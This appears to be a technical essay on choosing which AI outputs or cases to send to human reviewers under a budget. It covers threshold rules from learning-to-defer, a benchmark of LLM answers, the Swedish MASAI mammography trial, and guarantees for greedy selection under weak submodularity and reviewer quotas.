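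The argument also depends on how the organisation measures success. Many teams judge a classifier by its F1 score, which is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count true positives, false positives and false negatives. Because F1 is a ratio rather than a sum over cases, correcting one error changes the value of correcting the next, and the proof above no longer applies. Muric and Minton note that the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the F1 score it achieves. If the best attainable F1 is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4, and the most useful cases to review are no longer centred on 0.5.

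A poorly chosen measure can make review look worthless. One of the objectives that Muric and Minton optimise counts only true positives, so reviewing a case that the classifier would have accepted anyway adds nothing. A system can reach the maximum score without reviewers by labelling everything positive.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* tests the difference between the rankings on answers from language models. Its score for an answer is

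$$\frac{r\,c\,h}{q},$$

where $r$ is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, $c$ measures how readily a reviewer could repair it, $h$ is the severity of the error, and $q$ is the cost of the review. This is closely related to expected gain. Suppose a reviewer repairs a wrong answer with probability $c$ and never spoils a right one. The probability of error after review is then $r(1-c)$, so the expected gain is $r-r(1-c)=rc$, and multiplying by $h$ weights it by the harm.

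The benchmark has 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of them contain errors of types the experimenters chose, such as a wrong number or an overstated scope for a finding. The budget covers 20% of the answers, or 144 reviews, so any ranking leaves at least 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) unreviewed.

The two rankings left nearly the same share of wrong answers unreviewed, 60.5% when ranking by risk and 60.0% when ranking by review value. They differed more when the experimenters counted a reviewed answer as fixed only if the source documents determined the correction. By that count, the risk ranking fixed about 43 wrong answers and left 88.1% unfixed, while the review-value ranking fixed about 102 and left 71.6% unfixed. A random queue would have fixed about 32, so the risk ranking found nearly as many wrong answers as possible but did little better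 than chance at getting them fixed.

A second comparison used the same risk scores for both queues so that neither had a better error detector. Ranking by risk alone left a share of 0.767 still exposed after repair. Multiplying risk by $c$ lowered that share to 0.600, but also including severity raised it to 0.667.

However, the experiment's design partly determines its result. The experimenters set $c$ by hand for each type of error (1.00 for a wrong number and 0.09 for an overstated scope), and whether an answer counted as repairable also depended largely on its type. When they added 0.2 to the two ratings that determine $c$, the advantage of ranking by expected gain disappeared. It left 0.888 of the wrong answers exposed, compared with 0.881 for the risk ranking. No human reviewed anything in the main test. The results show how much the two rankings can differ, but an organisation would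 have to measure which errors its own reviewers can repair.

The review-value ranking also left a larger share of the severity-weighted errors unreviewed, 0.668 compared with 0.549 under the risk ranking. Its queue had filled up with wrong numbers, which are easy to fix but which the experimenters rated as the least severe. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether reviewers can act on severe errors they can't repair, for example by withdrawing the answer, which the main measure doesn't count as a benefit.

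In the benchmark, every review uses the same amount of the budget. If some reviews take longer than others, sorting by gain per minute is still sensible, but it isn't always optimal. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes. One case takes six minutes and has a gain of 0.30, and two others each take five minutes and have a gain of 0.20. The six-minute case has the highest gain per minute, but choosing it leaves no time for either of the others, so the total gain is 0.30. The two five-minute cases together give 0.40. This is the knapsack problem, which a computer can solve exactly by dynamic programming if the review times are whole minutes and the day isn't too long.

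### The rule for a stream of cases

An organisation with an endless stream can't sort all its cases, so it needs a cut-off. Theorem 3 of Okati and colleagues gives the best one for a fixed model. Let $g(x)$ be the expected gain from reviewing a case with features $x$, and let $b$ be the review budget as before. The best router defers a case exactly when $g(x)>t$, where $t$ is the value of $\tau\ge0$ that minimises

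$$\tau b+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(g(x)-\tau,\,0)\big].$$

Okati and colleagues prove this with a Lagrange multiplier, and there is a short way to see it. For any router $\pi$ that stays within the budget and any $\tau\ge0$, the average saving satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)g(x)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(x)(g(x)-\tau)\big]+\tau b\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(g(x)-\tau,0)\big]+\tau b .$$

Every $\tau$ therefore gives an upper limit on what any router can save, and $t$ gives the lowest of these limits. If gains vary smoothly across cases, the derivative of the limit with respect to $\tau$ is $b$ minus the share of cases with a gain above $\tau$. At the minimum, either exactly a share $b$ of cases has a gain above $t$, or $t=0$ because a smaller share has a positive gain. Either way, the threshold rule turns the two inequalities into equalities, so it reaches the lowest limit.

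A manager can also use the cut-off to estimate what extra review capacity is worth. If $t=0.05$ and people could review one more case in every thousand, the system would make about 0.05 fewer errors per thousand cases.

The theorem needs a small correction when many cases have the same gain. Suppose every case has a gain of 0.2 and people can take half of them. The formula gives $t=0.2$, and the rule defers nothing because no case has a gain strictly above $t$. Deferring a random half would gain an average of 0.1 across all cases. A router therefore has to break ties at the cut-off, as the optimal reject-option classifiers of Franc and colleagues do.

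### Alternating between the threshold and the model

An organisation that can retrain its model can also use this ranking during training. Okati and colleagues show why this might help. Training on all cases stops at settings where the gradients from individual cases (the directions and sizes of the changes that would reduce the error on each case) cancel out. If people then take some of those cases, the remaining gradients usually no longer cancel, so further training could improve the model on the cases it keeps. The exception is when the gradients from the deferred cases average zero.

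Their algorithm starts with a model trained on everything. It then repeats two steps:

1. Compute the gain on each training example as the model's loss minus the human's loss, and set aside the examples with the largest positive gains, up to a share $b$.
2. Continue training the model by gradient descent on the examples that remain.

Sorting the examples makes it unnecessary to calculate the threshold separately. Each round lowers the total loss because training improves the model while the router stays fixed, and re-sorting then finds the best router for the improved model. Okati and colleagues prove this under a condition on the size of the gradient steps. The procedure settles at a local minimum of the training loss, so it may not find the best pair of model and router.

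For losses that are convex in the model's parameters, they also bound how far the result can be from the best pair. Suppose that the loss changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance in parameter space, and that its curvature lies between $\Lambda_{\min}>0$ and $\Lambda_{\max}$. After enough rounds, with each round training the model to its optimum, the gap is at most

$$\frac{4H^2\Lambda_{\max}}{\Lambda_{\min}^2(1-b)^2}.$$

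More rounds of training don't reduce this number. It also grows with the budget and is 25 times as large at $b=0.8$ as at $b=0$.

The bound guarantees nothing beyond its own assumptions. If two settings of the parameters are a distance $D$ apart, the curvature condition means that the slope of the loss along the line between them changes by at least $\Lambda_{\min}D$. The slope always lies between $-H$ and $H$, so it changes by at most $2H$, and therefore $D\le 2H/\Lambda_{\min}$. The losses of the two models can differ by at most $HD\le 2H^2/\Lambda_{\min}$ on any case. But the bound on the gap is always at least $4H^2/\Lambda_{\min}$, twice as much, so a developer who picked the parameters at random and then used the best router for them would satisfy it too. The useful guarantee for this algorithm is that every round improves on the last one, and the rest of the case for it has to come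 from experiments.

A small synthetic experiment shows how much of the benefit comes from ranking and how much from retraining. Okati and colleagues generated 72 points from two curves, one gentle and one steep, and used a model that could fit only one curve. The simulated human was more accurate on some stretches than others, and deferrals were effectively uncapped.

| Model | Router | Average squared error |
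| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all cases | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained on all cases | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
| Retrained with deferral | Best for the original model | 0.0031 |
| Retrained with deferral | Best for the retrained model | 0.0009 |

Ranking by gain with the original model achieved three quarters of the total improvement. Retraining the model achieved the rest, but only when the router was updated to match. The retrained model performed poorly on the cases people were expected to handle, so pairing it with the old router was worse than not retraining. An organisation that updates its model but not its router could have the same problem.

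Okati and colleagues then tried two real datasets. One contains 24,783 tweets, each labelled by three to five crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other contains 10,000 Galaxy Zoo images of galaxies, each labelled by more than 30 people as one of two shapes. The comparison included the Mozannar–Sontag loss, two methods based on the model's confidence, and the fixed-model approach, which trains the model on all the data and then learns a router for it. The alternating algorithm achieved the lowest test error on both datasets, at $b=0.8$ for the tweets and $b=0.6$ for the galaxies.

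These budgets are very large. At $b=0.8$, people can label up to four of every five tweets, and a platform with that much reviewer capacity would hardly need a router. The human errors are also somewhat artificial. Okati and colleagues treated the most common label as correct and simulated a reviewer by drawing at random from people's labels. A simulated reviewer therefore can't be counted wrong on a tweet if all the crowdworkers agreed, even if they all misread it. This probably helps explain why the router sent people almost all of the tweets when there was no cap. It left some of the galaxy images with the model.

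The exact threshold rule also cannot be applied to new cases, because calculating the gain requires both the correct answer and the human's answer. The algorithm has both during training but neither for a new tweet, so Okati and colleagues train a second network to predict which cases the ideal router would defer. The organisation therefore deploys an approximation of the ideal router that the theorem describes.

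### Better error estimates, worse decisions

In the river-temperature study, Yu and colleagues tested how well an estimated ranking works when the model is frozen. They combined three tree-based classifiers and trained them on 1,086 days of weather and river-flow records from before 2011. They used 488 days from 2011 to 2014 for calibration and 1,208 days from 2015 onwards for testing. The classifier was right on 92.7% of the test days. The study used the costs given earlier and a simulated expert who was never wrong.

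One policy used Chow's rule with the classifier's confidence. Another used a separate model that estimated the risk of error from six groups of signals, including confidence, disagreement among the three classifiers and how unusual the day's measurements were. The separate model was slightly better at ranking errors. It gave a random misclassified day a higher risk than a random correctly classified day 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for confidence. But using it led to a higher cost per day, 0.567 compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule.

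Most of the difference came from unnecessary reviews. Each review costs 1, so the learned estimator's review rate of 44.0% accounts for 0.440 of its cost, and errors account for the other 0.127. Chow's rule had a review rate of 31.0% and an error cost of 0.106. So the learned estimator used more reviews and still had a slightly higher error cost. A policy with no reviews, which labelled days "warm" at a lower probability, cost 0.596. The learned estimator needed more than 500 expert reviews to improve on that by about 5%.

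The likely reason is that the cut-off for days the classifier labels "safe" is very low, a 1% risk of error. Applying it requires distinguishing a risk of 0.5% from one of 1.5%, and the estimator was trained on only 1,195 days, with about 98 errors. A measure of ranking quality averages over all pairs of days, so it is a poor guide to accuracy near 1%. The optimality proof requires the expected gain of each case, and a score can rank errors well but still estimate that gain badly.

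A fixed budget changes the comparison because it sets how many days are sent for review. Yu and colleagues therefore also fixed the share of days reviewed and ranked the days by each method's estimate of the saving. No method was best at every budget. A rejector trained on the raw measurements was best at 5–10%, Chow's rule at 15–20%, and plain selective classification at 30–50%. An organisation would have to test the methods at its own budget.

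The learned estimator did help with some other classifiers, and had a lower cost than Chow's rule on six of the 13 that Yu and colleagues tried. With a classifier they had deliberately made overconfident, it lowered the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. Much of this benefit seems to come from correcting the classifier's probabilities, since a simple correction that used only the confidence and the predicted label did about as well on average as using all six groups of signals. Recalibration is much simpler, so it seems sensible to try it first.

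Yu and colleagues then applied the system, without retraining, to ten other river stations, where the classifier's error rate ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. As a safeguard, the system set the risk of error to at least one half, above both cut-offs, whenever a day's measurements lay far from the training data. The safeguard flagged every day at the ten new stations, so the policy sent every day to the expert, at a cost of exactly 1 per day. This was the lowest cost at eight stations, and a learning-to-defer variant cost less at the other two. Chow's rule sent between 8.2% and 35.6% of days to the expert and never had the lowest cost, because it left most days to a classifier that was often wrong.

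Reviewing everything is a reasonable response to a broken classifier, but a limited budget rules it out, and the result also depends on a perfect expert. In a further test, the expert was right 95% of the time and had to review exactly half of the days. The average cost was 1.773 with the learned estimator, 1.778 with Chow's rule and 1.865 with no review. The two rankings were practically equivalent, and a learning-to-defer variant beat both when 30% of days were reviewed. The safeguard can alert an agency to an unfamiliar river, but it doesn't help the agency choose which days to check there.

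### The Swedish mammography trial

The studies above simulate their reviewers. The best evidence from real reviewers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. A person still read every examination, so the system allocated second readings and did not replace human decisions.

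The trial randomised 105,934 women between this procedure and standard double reading without AI. The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that the new procedure was not substantially worse, but the lower rate with AI could easily be due to chance.

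In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, a reduction of 44.2%. Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group received the score that required a second reader. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group.

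These results don't isolate the effect of how second readings were allocated, because the AI group differed from the control group in other ways too. According to the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score of every examination and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on the image highlighting suspicious areas. They were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists in the control group had none of this. Lång and colleagues write that they wanted to use the bias the AI would introduce, because a radiologist who knows that an examination is high-risk will look harder.

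The increase in detected cancers probably came from the scores and marks shown to radiologists. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so removing second readings probably lowers detection. In the trial, more than nine in ten women in the AI group had no second reading, yet radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in that group than in the control group. Allocating the remaining second readings well may have kept the losses small, but the trial can't show how small. That would require a third group in which radiologists see the same scores and marks, but the same number of second readings go to women chosen at random.

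The cancers found at each score give some indirect evidence that the allocation was sensible. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 208 of the 244 detected cancers were in the 2,875 examinations with a score of 10. Radiologists found only six in the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. These counts exaggerate the contrast to some degree, because they leave out the cancers that nobody found and because radiologists looked harder at the high-scoring examinations. Even so, a second reader would probably have found very few more cancers in the low-scoring examinations.

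The score still measures the risk of cancer, not the gain from a second reading. A second reading helps only if the second radiologist notices a cancer that the first one missed. Where cancer is very rare, this can't happen often, so a low score is a good reason to skip the second reading. A high score is a weaker reason to request one. A large, obvious tumour gets a high score, but the first radiologist will almost certainly see it. The second reading may be more useful for an examination that has a score of 9 and shows a faint shadow.

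## How greedy selection earns a guarantee under weak submodularity

Sorting cases once by expected gain finds the best set only if the gain from reviewing each case doesn't depend on which others are reviewed. Otherwise, the gains can change after the first pick, so the greedy algorithm recomputes them for every remaining case after each choice. To pick 20 cases from 100, it compares at most 1,810 candidate sets, far fewer than an exhaustive search would. But it never removes a case once it has chosen it, so it can miss the best set.

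Suppose a moderator has time to check two posts. Checking X would correct wrongful removals 1, 2, 4 and 5, checking Y would correct 1, 2 and 3, and checking Z would correct 4, 5 and 6. The greedy algorithm picks X first because it corrects the most. Either Y or Z then corrects only one more, for a total of five. Checking Y and Z would have corrected all six.

In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved a limit on this kind of loss. If the objective is submodular and monotone (adding a case never lowers the value of the set), the greedy algorithm attains at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value for any budget. Nemhauser and Wolsey showed the same year that no algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction if it learns about the objective only by evaluating a polynomial number of sets, as Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues recount in *Submodular Maximization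 Beyond Non-negativity* (2019).

### The submodularity ratio

Many useful objectives aren't submodular. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, studied how to choose $k$ of $n$ variables to predict another variable by linear regression. Two variables may each explain little of the variance alone but a great deal together, which violates submodularity. Commercial statistics packages use greedy selection for this problem, and it tends to work well, even on highly correlated data where earlier theory gave no useful guarantee.

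Das and Kempe explained this with the submodularity ratio. For a monotone objective $F$, the ratio $\gamma$ is the largest number, at most 1, such that

$$\sum_{x\in S}\big[F(L\cup\{x\})-F(L)\big]\ \ge\ \gamma\,\big[F(L\cup S)-F(L)\big]$$

for every pair of sets $L$ and $S$ with no items in common. On the left, each item in $S$ joins $L$ alone, and the gains are added up. On the right, all of $S$ joins $L$ at once. A monotone objective is submodular exactly when $\gamma=1$. At $\gamma=0.5$, a group of items can be worth up to twice the sum of its separate gains. The ratio can also be 0, for instance when a review counts only if a second reviewer confirms it, and then the guarantee below is empty.

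### Why the gap shrinks every round

To prove the guarantee for a budget of $k$ items, let $F$ be monotone with $F(\varnothing)=0$ and $\gamma>0$. Let $O$ be the best set of at most $k$ items, and let $S_i$ be the greedy algorithm's set after $i$ rounds. The remaining gap is $D_i=F(O)-F(S_i)$.

Adding all of $O$ to $S_i$ produces a set that contains $O$, and by monotonicity this set is worth at least $F(O)$. So

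$$D_i\ \le\ F(S_i\cup O)-F(S_i).$$

The definition of $\gamma$, with $S_i$ as the starting set, then gives

$$F(S_i\cup O)-F(S_i)\ \le\ \frac1\gamma\sum_{x\in O\setminus S_i}\big[F(S_i\cup\{x\})-F(S_i)\big].$$

The sum has at most $k$ terms. Every item in it is still available, and the greedy algorithm picks the available item with the largest gain, so no term exceeds the gain it actually makes in the next round, which is $D_i-D_{i+1}$. Hence $D_i\le\frac{k}{\gamma}(D_i-D_{i+1})$, or

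$$D_{i+1}\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{k}\Big)D_i .$$

Each round closes at least a share $\gamma/k$ of the remaining gap. The gap starts at $F(O)$, so after $k$ rounds it is at most $(1-\gamma/k)^kF(O)$. Since $1-z\le e^{-z}$ for every $z$, this is at most $e^{-\gamma}F(O)$, and therefore

$$F(S_k)\ \ge\ \big(1-e^{-\gamma}\big)F(O).$$

Das and Kempe first proved this for regression. *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications* (Das and Kempe, 2018) states it for set functions in general. The table gives the guaranteed fraction of the best value. The two middle columns use the slightly stronger form $1-(1-\gamma/k)^k$.

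| $\gamma$ | Budget of 2 | Budget of 20 | Any budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Harshaw and colleagues prove that, for any $\gamma$, no algorithm that evaluates only a polynomial number of sets can guarantee a larger fraction than $1-e^{-\gamma}$. They start with an objective under which every set of $k$ items is worth at most slightly more than $1-e^{-\gamma}$. Then they choose $k$ items at random and change the objective so that this set is worth 1. The two objectives agree on every set that overlaps little with the chosen set, and on all large enough sets, so the algorithm will almost certainly never evaluate a set on which they differ. The result doesn't apply to someone who can use extra knowledge of the problem, such as which posts come from the same account, to search for the best set directly.

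### Three items and two reviews

Suppose a model has assessed a long contract. A reviewer can check the summary ($a$), the first half ($b$) or the second half ($c$), and has time for two. The value of a set of checks is the expected loss it averts.

| Set | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $ab$ | $ac$ | $bc$ | $abc$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

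The summary repeats part of each half, so either half is worth less to someone who has already read the summary. The two halves together are worth more than the sum of their separate values, perhaps because they contradict each other and a reader needs both to notice.

$\gamma$ is the smallest ratio over all starting sets and groups of additions. If the reviewer has already checked $a$, adding $b$ or $c$ alone gains 0.10, but adding both gains 0.35. The separate gains add up to 0.20, so the ratio is $0.20/0.35\approx0.57$. The next lowest ratio is $0.50/0.60\approx0.83$, from adding $b$ and $c$ to the empty set, so $\gamma$ is about 0.57.

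The greedy algorithm picks $a$ first because it has the highest value alone. Either half then adds 0.10, for a total of 0.40. The best pair is $b$ and $c$, worth 0.60, so the greedy algorithm reaches 67% of the best value. The general bound guarantees just over 43%, or 0.26, and the form for a budget of two guarantees 49%, or 0.29. The argument about the gap holds in both rounds. The gap starts at 0.60, and the first round must reduce it to 0.43 or less and reduces it to 0.30. The second round must then close at least 0.086 and closes 0.10.

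Recomputing the gains didn't help here because the mistake was in the first choice, and sorting the items once would have led to the same result. Recomputing helps more when items duplicate each other. Das and Kempe also analyse sorting the variables once and taking the top $k$. For regression, they prove that this achieves at least a fraction $\gamma/\lambda$ of the best value, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any $k$ variables. If the variables are uncorrelated, $\lambda$ is 1, but if $k$ of them are near-copies of each other, it is close to $k$. With 20 near-copies, the guarantee is about 5% at best. The greedy algorithm would take one copy and then choose other variables, because the remaining copies would add almost nothing.

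### What someone has to know to use the guarantee

With three items, $\gamma$ can be found by hand. With $n$ items, there are $3^n$ ways to put each one in the starting set, in the group of additions, or in neither. That is about 3.5 billion ways for 20 cases and far too many to check for 100. Researchers therefore prove lower bounds on $\gamma$ from the structure of the objective, as they have for support vector machines. Das and Kempe show that in regression $\gamma$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue of any correlation matrix of $2k$ of the variables. This bound can be very loose. In their experiments, the matrices were close to singular, so the eigenvalue was near zero, but $\gamma$ was much larger.

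The proof also assumes that the algorithm can compute the value of each set exactly. In practice an organisation would estimate it from past data. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, extend the guarantee to an estimated objective that is within a factor $1\pm\beta$ of the true one on every set that the greedy algorithm evaluates. It doesn't matter how wrong the estimates are on other sets. With $\rho=(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, the guaranteed fraction becomes

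$$\frac{\rho\gamma/k}{1-\rho(1-\gamma/k)}\Big(1-\rho^k\big(1-\gamma/k\big)^k\Big).$$

Even small errors in the estimates reduce this fraction a lot. For a submodular objective and a budget of 20, it is 0.64 with exact values, 0.54 if the estimates can be off by 1%, and 0.31 if they can be off by 5%. With a budget of 100 and errors of up to 5%, it is under 0.09. The guarantee gets worse as the budget grows because the error is a share of the whole set's value, while the algorithm compares single additions. The hundredth case may add only 1% to the total, which an error of 5% can easily hide.

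This is a worst case, in which the errors always favour the wrong item. If an estimate is too high by the same factor for every set, the order of the gains doesn't change and the greedy algorithm makes the same choices. An organisation should still be cautious about applying the 63% figure to an objective it has only estimated.

### Benefits minus costs

The proof's first step requires a monotone objective, but review objectives often aren't monotone. In the six-case example, the reviewer is worse than the model on case D, so adding D lowers the value of any set. A price per review can have the same effect.

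Harshaw and colleagues study objectives of the form $g(S)-c(S)$, where $g$ is a monotone benefit with submodularity ratio $\gamma$ and $c$ is an additive cost, meaning each item $x$ adds a fixed amount $c_x\ge0$. The six cases fit this form. The benefit is the number of errors the model would have made on the reviewed cases, and the cost is the number the reviewer will make on them.

The ordinary greedy algorithm picks the item with the largest net gain, which can go badly wrong. This example adapts theirs to review. Auditing an entire account would correct 100 wrongful removals, at a cost equivalent to 99.49 removals. Checking any one of 99 single posts would correct one of those same removals at a cost of 0.5. The organisation can carry out ten reviews. The audit has a net gain of 0.51 and each post has a net gain of 0.50, so the greedy algorithm orders the audit. After that no post adds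 anything, and it stops with a total of 0.51. Ten single posts would have given 5. With a budget of $k$ posts, the best total is $k/2$ while the greedy algorithm still gets 0.51, so it does not guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total.

The audit looks good because it takes credit for benefits that cheaper reviews could have supplied later. The distorted greedy algorithm avoids this by discounting benefits in the early rounds and counting costs in full. In round $i$ of $k$, it finds the item with the highest value of

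$$\Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{k}\Big)^{k-i}\big[g(S\cup\{x\})-g(S)\big]-c_x ,$$

where $S$ is the set so far. It adds the item if this value is positive and adds nothing in that round if it isn't.

With $\gamma=1$ and ten rounds, the weight on benefits rises from 0.39 in the first round to 1 in the last. In the first round, the audit scores about $39-99.5$ and a single post scores $0.39-0.5$, both negative. The algorithm adds nothing until the fourth round, when the weight passes 0.5. It then adds one post per round and ends with seven, for a net value of 3.5. The organisation can still fill the three empty places with posts, which would bring the total to the best value of 5.

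The weights may look arbitrary, but they make the proof work. Let $O$ now be the set with the best net value. Harshaw and colleagues track the discounted benefit of the current set minus its cost. In round $i$ this quantity rises for two reasons. The new item contributes its discounted net gain, and by the same averaging as in the earlier proof this is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{k}\Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{k}\Big)^{k-i}\big[g(O)-g(S)\big]-\frac{c(O)}{k}.$$

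The weight on the benefits already collected also goes up, which contributes $\frac{\gamma}{k}(1-\frac{\gamma}{k})^{k-i}g(S)$. When the two are added, the terms in $g(S)$ cancel, so the rise no longer depends on what the algorithm has chosen so far. Summing over the $k$ rounds shows that the final set $R$ satisfies

$$g(R)-c(R)\ \ge\ \big(1-e^{-\gamma}\big)\,g(O)-c(O).$$

The guarantee counts only a fraction of the best set's benefit but subtracts its full cost. It is therefore positive only when the cost is below 63% of the benefit if $\gamma=1$, or below 39% if $\gamma=0.5$. For two reviews in the six-case example, the best set is B and C, with a benefit of 0.55 and a cost of 0.07. The guarantee is $0.63\times0.55-0.07\approx0.28$, compared with a best value of 0.48. The algorithm picks C and then B, so it finds the best set. If the reviewer made two thirds as many errors as the model,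 the guarantee would be below zero, and an organisation could meet it by reviewing nothing.

The weights depend on $\gamma$, which people rarely know. Harshaw and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with successively smaller guesses for $\gamma$ and keeping the best set. If each guess is 10% below the last, this takes 25 runs. The guessing weakens the guarantee by an amount proportional to the step size.

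One experiment tested these algorithms on the problem of choosing which measurements to make on 506 Boston homes, when each measurement has a cost. With up to 15 measurements allowed, the ordinary greedy algorithm got stuck after seven, and the distorted versions found larger sets with a higher net value. With no cap, the ordinary algorithm did better than the distorted variant designed for that setting. So the distortion protects against items like the audit, but it can make results slightly worse where there are none. Running both algorithms and keeping the better set takes little computation if a computer can evaluate the objective.

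### Quotas for individual reviewers

A single cap is enough only if reviewers are interchangeable, but a moderator who reads only German can't take the French cases. Suppose each case belongs to one reviewer's list and each reviewer has a quota. A set of cases is allowed if it gives no reviewer more cases than their quota.

This is an example of a matroid constraint. A matroid is a family of allowed sets with three properties:

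1. The empty set is allowed.
2. Every subset of an allowed set is allowed.
3. If $A$ and $B$ are allowed and $B$ has more items than $A$, then $B$ contains some item outside $A$ that can join $A$ without making it a forbidden set.

Quotas have the first two properties. They also have the third because, if $B$ contains more cases than $A$, some reviewer has more cases in $B$ than in $A$, so that reviewer has room in $A$ for a case that is only in $B$. The matroid's rank is the size of the largest allowed set. If the German reviewer can take three cases and the French reviewer two, and both have enough cases waiting, the rank is 5. A single cap of $k$ is the special case with one reviewer.

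Not every staffing rule is a matroid. Suppose Anna and Ben can each take any one case, each case gets at most one reviewer, and the value depends on who takes it. The items are then pairs of a case and a reviewer. One plan has a single item, which gives case 1 to Anna. Another has two items, which give case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Anna. Neither item of the second plan can be added to the first, because case 1 already has a reviewer and Anna already has a case. The results below don't cover this situation.

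With an additive objective, quotas cause no difficulty, since each reviewer takes the cases with the largest positive gains on their own list. With a monotone submodular objective, the greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the case with the largest gain that still fits the quotas. Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that it attains at least half of the best value, and sometimes it attains only half. Suppose Anna can check either $x$ or $y$, Ben can check only $z$, and each has time for one case. Checking $x$ or $z$ would reveal the same wrongful removal, and checking $y$ would reveal a different one. All three have the same gain at first, so the greedy algorithm may start with $x$, and then Ben's review adds nothing. Giving Anna $y$ would have corrected two removals instead of one.

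### Why quotas are harder below $\gamma=1$

The proof relied on every item of the best set staying available until the greedy algorithm picks it or the budget runs out. This holds under a single cap, but it can fail under a quota. Once Anna has used her last place on $x$, she can't review $y$, however valuable $y$ later becomes. If the objective is submodular, the loss is limited, because $y$ was worth no more than $x$ when the algorithm chose between them and can't become more valuable as the set grows. But if $\gamma$ is below 1, the value of $y$ can rise after it has become unavailable.

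For years it was unclear how much harm this could do. In September 2026, Feldman and Ward proved in *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* that for any $\gamma<1$ the greedy algorithm guarantees no constant fraction of the best value. In their example, two items compete for one place, and many ordinary items each have a place of their own. The greedy algorithm takes the competing item that is worth twice as much at the start, but the other would have made the ordinary items more valuable. The total value of the ordinary items grows without limit, as the logarithm of their number, if that other item is chosen, and levels off if it isn't.

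Logarithms grow very slowly, so the greedy algorithm's loss in this example is limited at realistic sizes. At $\gamma=0.5$ and rank 100, the algorithm still gets about 45% of the best value. The fraction falls to one ninth only with about 2.4 billion items.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids*, showed in October that the worst case is much worse than this. For a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the fraction that the greedy algorithm can guarantee falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt r$ as the rank $r$ grows. They prove a guarantee of this order and give an example that matches it up to a constant factor.

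Their example multiplies the contested places. In terms of review, imagine eight specialists who can each take one case, and 92 ordinary cases that each have a place of their own, so that the rank is 100. Each specialist chooses between a routine case, which always averts a loss of 1, and a background case, which averts nothing by itself but makes the ordinary reviews more useful. If people review $t$ routine cases, $q$ background cases and $s$ ordinary cases, the value at $\gamma=0.5$ is

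$$t+\frac{11.5\,(q+1)\,s}{11.5\,(q+1)+s}.$$

At the start, a routine case adds 1, an ordinary case adds 0.92 and a background case adds 0. The greedy algorithm therefore gives all eight specialists routine cases, which leaves no specialist for the background cases, and then takes the 92 ordinary cases, for a total of 18.2. Choosing the background cases instead of the routine ones would have given a total of 48.7, so the greedy algorithm gets 37% of what was possible.

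The square root comes from choosing how many specialists to include. With $k$ specialists, $N$ ordinary cases, and $N/k$ in place of the constant 11.5, the greedy algorithm's total is roughly $k+N/k$, while the better set is worth roughly $N/2$. The greedy total is smallest, at about $2\sqrt N$, when $k$ is about $\sqrt N$. The ratio of the greedy total to the better set's value is then about $4/\sqrt N$.

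### Adding randomness

A randomised version of the algorithm has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the rank. Chen, Feldman and Karbasi (2017), in *Weakly Submodular Maximization Beyond Cardinality Constraints*, analysed residual random greedy, which repeats two steps until no places are left:

1. List the cases that would fill all the remaining places with the largest total of separate gains. With quotas, this means taking each reviewer's best remaining cases, up to the number of places that reviewer has left.
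2. Pick one case from the list at random, with equal probabilities, and add it to the set.

They prove that its expected value is at least $(1+1/\gamma)^{-2}$ times the best value. At $\gamma=0.5$, this factor is $1/9$ for any rank. The table compares this guarantee, at the same $\gamma$, with the one Zhang and colleagues prove for the plain greedy algorithm and with the fraction of the best value that the plain algorithm gets in the worst version of their first example.

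| Rank | Plain greedy, guaranteed | Plain greedy, in the example | Residual random greedy, guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.374 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.124 | 0.111 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.111 |

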